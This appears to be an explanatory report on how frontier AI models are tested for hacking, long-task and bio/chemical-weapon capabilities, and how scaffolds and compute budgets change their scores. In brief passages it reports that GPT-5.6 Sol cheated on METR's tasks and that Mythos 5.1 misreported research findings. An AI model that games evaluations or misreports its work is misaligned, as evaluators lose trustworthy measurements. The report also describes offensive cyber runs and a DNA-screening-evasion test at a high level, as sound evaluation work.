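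Besides trying known techniques, the models formed theories about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is also the best evidence against the suspicion that models do well on hacking tests because they remember published solutions, since Zero Energy was new and had no official solution.

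The result has serious limits, and AISI spends much of its technical report on them. The most important is that no security team watched for alarms and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack, although the machines were running automated protection. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's nearly two days. In a company that monitors its network around the clock, staff would have had that long to notice the intruder and shut it out. AISI's results therefore show that the models can get past this network's security measures, but not that they can do so before somebody stops them.

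A misconfigured router in the range also helped the models. It let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a step AISI had meant to require. The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in. Real companies make such mistakes too, and attackers exploit them, but AISI set out to test a network without one. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded, so the mistake did not make the rest of the attack easy.

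AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also only had to obtain one administrator's credentials, not find valuable research, copy it out or do any damage.

Zero Energy also differs from real networks in some ways that could make it either easier or harder to attack. It is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It has no real users for an attacker to trick, and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a large organisation. A model that can defeat Zero Energy might struggle with a well-run cloud system but find a neglected hospital network easier.

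In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI stresses that it tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could get the released models to do. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve these results, so even the perfect score is not an upper limit on what the models can do.

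The results affect how OpenAI classifies its models. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can invent and carry out a complete attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests the second condition almost directly. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch, and AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

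*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. This may not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no agreed definition and Irregular's toughest targets may have had protections that Zero Energy lacked. But OpenAI's threshold also depends on the word "hardened", so whether a model has crossed it depends partly on which targets the tester counts as hardened.

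Scores on short exercises can also reveal little about a model's ability to carry out a full attack. On Irregular's small network-attack challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, yet one model failed every run of Zero Energy and the other succeeded in every run that finished. Both did much worse on evasion (avoiding detection), scoring 51% and 52%. That weakness matters when interpreting the Zero Energy results, because nobody in that test was looking for the intruder.

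### Long software and research tasks

METR's tests of long software tasks had the same shortage of hard problems. In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would stay below 15 hours. In early March, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

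METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were at least 16 hours long, so the lower end of the interval is more informative. Even 8.5 hours is more than three times the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from the previous November.

METR could not find an upper limit on the abilities of the next model, Mythos 5, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. METR considered the results consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. But when the tasks are too easy for a model, the results are also consistent with faster progress, so the reassurance came mainly from the existing trend and from Anthropic.

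For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained no robust horizon because of the model's cheating.

In November 2026, METR published an update in which Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They used a broader set of tasks than the original suite, including some that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended. METR estimated that the time horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth per year. Its original work had found a doubling time of seven months, a rate of a little over threefold growth per year.

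The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

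A plausible explanation for this gap is that developers have improved models' programming and mathematics mainly through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check success immediately, by running the code or verifying the answer. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised inflated claims about AI, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

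The weakness matters a great deal for METR's main concern, the automation of AI research, because a model that can't tell a promising experiment from a pointless one needs a person to choose for it, however well it writes the code. But the model can still make that person faster. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Poor results on judgement tasks are therefore evidence against full automation, but much weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up research.

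### The dispute over what the scores mean

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but considered it too dangerous for general release. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million in computing credits. Critics suspected exaggeration. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" (Security Point Break, *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype*, 2026). He argued that good benchmark results did not yet mean the model was equally dangerous in the real world. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several hacking benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

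The research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June 2026. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills that an attacker needs and that much of the debate had treated as one. The first is finding a flaw in software, and the second is exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI agreed with Anthropic about exploit development. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than that both models were ahead of the trend. Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, and several describe the flaw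 to the model at the start, so the index provides little evidence of whether a model could have found the flaw itself.

Epoch AI also worked out why informed people had disagreed. Some of the early comparisons used an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks then available, which hid the difference between them. The gap became clear only when researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

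The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. No public benchmark for this skill was still difficult enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the flaws that 21 organisations had reported. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with the surge in spending that came with Project Glasswing. If the companies had spent as much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. Testing this would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

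Some evidence suggests that older models could have done well. The security startup AISLE found that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as evidence that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and when a program has few flaws left, even an excellent tool will find little more than a good one.

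The companies in Project Glasswing were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. These are the companies' own accounts, not controlled comparisons.

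Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). This matters because checking false alarms takes skilled people a lot of time, and attackers have to do it as well as defenders. The same article quotes an unnamed user who said that Mythos found more than earlier models even with a weaker prompt, which would lower the skill an attacker needs. Epoch AI rejected the idea that the model's abilities were "just hype", and expected that if such a model became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

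Zero Energy has since weakened one form of the sceptics' argument, that models had succeeded only on puzzles and ranges with a way in. This was a fair criticism in the spring, but by December two models had repeatedly found their own way through a network that professionals had tried to secure. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their risks. The criticism that a test without defenders exaggerates the danger still applies.

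For other kinds of work, there is now stronger evidence that test scores exaggerate what models can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam adds that the gap between benchmarks and practice is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's internal tools could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

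Disappointing results on office work are weak grounds for doubting the hacking results, because a break-in, unlike most office work, gives immediate proof of success. Staying hidden may be the exception, since an intruder can go for days without learning that a defender has noticed. Evasion was also the skill on which Irregular found almost no progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges, which would let it test evasion directly.

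## What have the tests found about help with biological and chemical weapons?

Models now answer difficult virology questions far better than virologists do. But in the largest public trial in a real laboratory, novices who could use mid-2025 models completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence like this because nobody can responsibly make a biological weapon to test a model's advice.

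Testers use substitutes instead. They ask a model expert questions, describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, or have it write a protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). They ask specialists to plan an attack on paper with the model's help and rate how useful it was. They also run uplift trials with harmless laboratory work. None of these covers the whole path to a weapon. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says it could not check by experiment whether the model's biological designs would work. Specialists may also judge a plan feasible when it would fail, or dismiss one that would succeed.

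### Questions about laboratory work

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, has 279 questions about practical laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and 172 of them require the model to interpret an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test therefore measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

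Human experts scored 22% on average, and Anthropic considers a model's result notable if it matches that. Its recent models have all scored more than twice as high:

| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
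| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

Anthropic updated its version of the test in September 2026 to support newer models' reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored three points above Mythos 5 before the update and four points below it afterward, so gaps of this size between recent models mean little. The test is also now of little use for decisions about new models, because every recent one scores far above the level that was supposed to cause concern. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test now complements SecureBio's VCT. It covers similar laboratory skills but concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

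The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern with its own open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model first beat the biology experts in 2024, and the best models later exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%. "Equivalent experience" could mean four years in biosecurity policy, so some of these experts may not have been working laboratory scientists. The results are also a year old. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates them to December 2025 and says they cover two years of testing.

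Other tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measure something closer to practical help. In late 2024, AISI first saw models write protocols that its assessors judged accurate, and it has since shown that such protocols are feasible in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals. It also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. A protocol that is feasible in a lab is stronger evidence of practical help than a correct answer to a question, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow the protocol.

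On longer written tasks, a model can score below a warning level just because its answers are brief. Anthropic uses two tasks in which a model must plan a complex virology process from start to finish, and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one but 0.77 on the other, where the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded.

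In another SecureBio test, a model has to design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. This low score gives limited reassurance, because the automatic marking can reject designs that might work and accept ones that would not. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

### A trial in a real laboratory

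Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work, in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

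Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

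Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is also very wide, ranging from a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate.

The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With only nine successes, the trial had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It would have had a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% without models to about 12% with them, and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%.

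Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% versus 63%. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

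Mid-2025 models therefore probably didn't triple novices' chances on a typical task, but the trial can't distinguish between no benefit and a doubling. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so even the nine who succeeded had not shown that they could complete such a project alone. The result is weak evidence about models released a year later, or about people who build better tools around a model or train it further on biology. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

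AISI has drawn a more worrying conclusion from its internal studies, which found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is compatible with the findings of Hong and colleagues' trial, where five people completed the core tasks without a model. A novice's success with a model therefore doesn't show that the novice needed the model.

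### Why high scores and a null result can both be right

Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A written test can't measure these skills, and a chatbot can't easily teach them. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

But tacit skill does not fully explain the trial's results. Growing cells requires a lot of it, and more than half of the internet group still succeeded. The model group struggled to assemble DNA, often because the models gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix that without any improvement in people's manual skills. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems built for biology make fewer such errors, and specialists who tested Mythos 5 a year later praised its design work. A repeat of the trial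 with current models might well give a different result.

How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Specialists write test questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Using the models more didn't seem to help, since heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People may need to learn how to use a model well, and the four hours of general training everyone received beforehand may have been too little.

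Anthropic also found that the more its testers already knew, the more Mythos 5 helped them with chemistry. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Chemists with doctorates also benefited from Mythos 5 in a small comparison of seven who had the model with three who had only the internet. If trained people gain more from these models, a null result with novices offers some reassurance about amateurs but very little about a well-funded team of scientists.

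The headline results may also contradict each other less than they seem to. A 1.4-fold benefit would be real help to a novice, but a trial with nine successes would usually fail to detect it.

### How Anthropic turns the evidence into a decision

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches this threshold if the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

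Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, although it found this hard to establish with full confidence. It said the model's results were strong enough that it would need compelling evidence to decide otherwise. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialized in plant disease and three did not. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

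Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show how much of the specialists' usual advantage the model removed. When Anthropic repeated it with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Together, the two rounds suggest that expertise mattered surprisingly little on this task, which is worrying even if non-specialists don't outperform specialists.

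The evidence against dangerous capability came mainly from tests in which people tried to use Mythos 5 to plan an attack. Five teams of three, each including a biologist with a doctorate, produced plans that all had critical gaps. Specialists found that the model was good at combining published ideas but rarely produced new ones. It also gave overoptimistic plans and sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried on. Anthropic also gave some weight to its experience that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

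Some of these weaknesses may not last. Anthropic expected that better prompts and software could probably make the model invent fewer citations. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, which takes more expertise to notice. A decision that relies on a model's weaknesses depends on the assumption that skilled attackers can't work around them.

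Anthropic also added protections beyond those the CB-1 label required. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biological research, and offered Mythos 5's biological abilities only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next generation. These protections would limit the damage from ordinary users if the CB-2 judgement were wrong. They would do much less against a determined state, which Anthropic thought could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing its files.

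In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either, citing many of the same weaknesses. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. The Mythos 5.1 decision relied on the opinions of very few people. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry specialists rated the model's help at about 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. Anthropic also suspected that the helpful-only version its specialists used had worse judgement than the release version, so the tests may have understated the model's abilities.

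An outside review on LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the decision but found the evidence limited. It estimated that fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the human tests. It also questioned an automated test in which Mythos 5.1 predicted how well RNA sequences would perform and designed better ones. The model scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people on the prediction part, but the reviewers calculated that those people had received resources worth two to ten times as much as the model's. More computing power might have raised its score. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of biological and chemical risk, although it had brought in outside testers for other risks.

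Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again placed it below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a new exercise with two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were.

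Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agreed that such a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but objected to Anthropic's method. The company gathers many results and then makes an overall judgement, without saying what score would have led to a different one. Mowshowitz expected that somebody would eventually find a way around the models' usual failures, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

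The doubt is reasonable. Comparing each model with the last works well when abilities grow gradually and the same weaknesses persist. But if someone discovers a better way to use a model that Anthropic has already tested and released, the danger could rise without a new model to trigger another round of tests.

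## How much does the result depend on prompts, tools and computing budget?

For hacking, the result depends heavily on prompts, tools and computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in 2026 the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking exercises was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 14 hours with 50 million. On some other kinds of task, a larger budget or a better scaffold made almost no difference. Testers therefore can't correct a low score by adding a standard allowance, and have to find out how far they can raise it.

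### Raising a score without training

The easiest way to improve a model's score is to write a better prompt. Testers can clarify an ambiguous instruction, include a few solved examples or ask the model to split the task into parts. They can also ask it to reason step by step, so that it works out intermediate results before answering. Reasoning models now do this unprompted, so asking probably helps less than it once did.

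Tools let a model do things that it can't do by writing text alone, such as running a program or checking whether an attack worked. They can greatly raise its score on a test. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas, accuracy on one family of questions rose from near zero to about two thirds when models could use tools to work through the available evidence. Gains on other families were smaller.

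Scaffolds differ in how they organise the model's work. METR (2026) uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time-horizon measurements. ReAct is a basic loop in which the model issues a command and sees the result. Triframe uses several instances of the model at every step. One advises on strategy, others propose actions, and others compare and rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. In other designs, the instances criticise each other's work or debate the answer.

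A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more. Compaction deals with this by replacing the older part of the history with a summary the model writes itself. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set their scaffold to do this whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, which allowed runs to continue for millions of tokens. However, the summary may leave out something the model later needs.

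A person can also help a model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives CAPTCHAs, policy refusals and infrastructure failures as examples. An attacker would deal with these by hand. Testers can do the same in a handful of runs but not across hundreds of tasks, which is one reason large benchmarks can understate a model's best performance.

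### The early evidence

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure such gains on a common scale. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 60% on a test with the help of a new technique. Without the technique, developers would need a larger amount, C′, to train a model that scores 60%. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raises the score on this test as much as training with five times the computing would.

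Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Giving a few solved examples had a gain above 26 on one set of language tests, but a smaller gain on others. An agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on a programming test, but it used about 80 times as much computing per answer.

These numbers are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the techniques also required a little fine-tuning, so the list overstates what prompting and scaffolding achieve alone. The gains are also often narrow. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator improves at arithmetic and not much else.

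Their argument about cost has held up better. The computing to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, which few organisations could afford, but many people can write a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protections at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous, to leave room for improvements found after testing.

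When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, the result depended on the scaffold. METR received the model on September 3, a week after receiving an earlier version, and stopped testing on September 9. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that with METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models, although it made sensible plans and gave good advice. METR then adapted the scaffold to those strengths, so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The new agent performed about as well as one built on the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

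METR expected more computing or a small amount of fine-tuning to raise the score further, because only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect something the model fundamentally couldn't do. The adapted agent also drew on the abilities of the models that o1-preview was advising, so some of the improvement may have come from them. But the same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the original scaffold suited o1-preview unusually badly.

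### Trying the same task many times

If a model has a probability p of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) in a hundred.

METR (2026) cites figures showing that the accuracy of AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests, rose from close to zero with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. These gains were possible because a computer could test each program. When no automatic check exists, someone has to pick the right answer from the attempts. Research that METR cites found that the usual methods of choosing, such as taking the most common answer, stop improving after several hundred attempts.

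Real attempts are also not independent, because the same model makes all of them, with the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose the 2% is an average over many targets, and the model breaks into half of them 4% of the time and can never break into the rest. With a hundred attempts on each target, it would break into about 98% of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% overall. In the extreme case, the model always breaks into 2% of targets and never into the others, so repeating the attempts gains nothing.

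A failed attempt may also change the target. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that an attacker can analyse their own copy of a program as often as they like, but that a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. They assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at targets like the login page. Even then, the attacker may be able to build an imitation of the target and practise on it first.

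Wei and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget, equivalent to eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. They raised the agent's success rate on a set of high-school hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. They gave the model more and longer attempts, had it rewrite its own prompt after a failure and redesign its own scaffold, and tried further training. The gains shrank as they added attempts and lengthened runs. The test set had only 36 puzzles and the model was a modest one that anyone could download, so the exact figure may not carry over to stronger systems.

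Testers' choice of how to count attempts can change a published score completely. As *CT0* (2026) notes, recent OpenAI system cards report the chance that at least one of 12 attempts solves a hacking puzzle, which the company estimates from 16 runs. If two of the 16 runs succeed, the success rate for a single attempt is 12.5%. The chance that 12 runs picked from the 16 include at least one of the two successes is much higher:

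1 − C(14, 12) / C(16, 12) = 1 − 91 / 1,820 = 95%

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a total of a. The 95% figure is the better guide to what a persistent attacker could do, but comparing it with another model's single-attempt score would be badly misleading.

### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, testers had reason to keep budgets small, because most models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mainly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular each ran a selection of their private hacking tasks with unusually large limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both older and newer models did better, but those released from November 2025 onwards improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget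 rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, for example, going from 50 million tokens to 100 million adds no more than going from one million to two million, but uses fifty times as many additional tokens. Testers can keep raising the success rate this way for a long time, but the expense soon becomes hard to justify.

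A single run was still cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. Testing becomes expensive because it takes many runs. At $10 each, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks cost $10,000. A criminal who cares about only one target can spend that whole amount on it.

The second AISI study, which found horizons of two and 14 hours, suggests why budgets matter so much. On both AISI's hacking exercises and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, and AISI expects a week's work to take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon. No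 model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller.

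Newer models gain more mainly because they can solve harder tasks and succeed at them more often. McFadyen and colleagues found less consistent evidence that newer models use fewer tokens on tasks they can already solve. Progress is also less even than the averages suggest. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Even large test budgets can be small compared with the cost of human work. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* discusses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages, while running the models costs a few dollars at most. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could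 not.

The same token limit can also cost very different amounts on different models. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, though this helps only if that model has some chance of succeeding. NIST reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Reporting the limit with the result lets readers tell how much effort the success took.

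### Where extra effort gains little

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets also help on tasks other than hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from the top of the usual budget range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
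|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already generous, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant for programming. On the same two benchmarks, AISI found performance rose by about 25% as the token budget increased from one million to ten million.

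On HealthBench, by contrast, a computing budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference, even though the usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and a model can't test medical advice in this way. McFadyen and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the models may have lacked the knowledge, or that the scaffold or the automatic marking may have been at fault.

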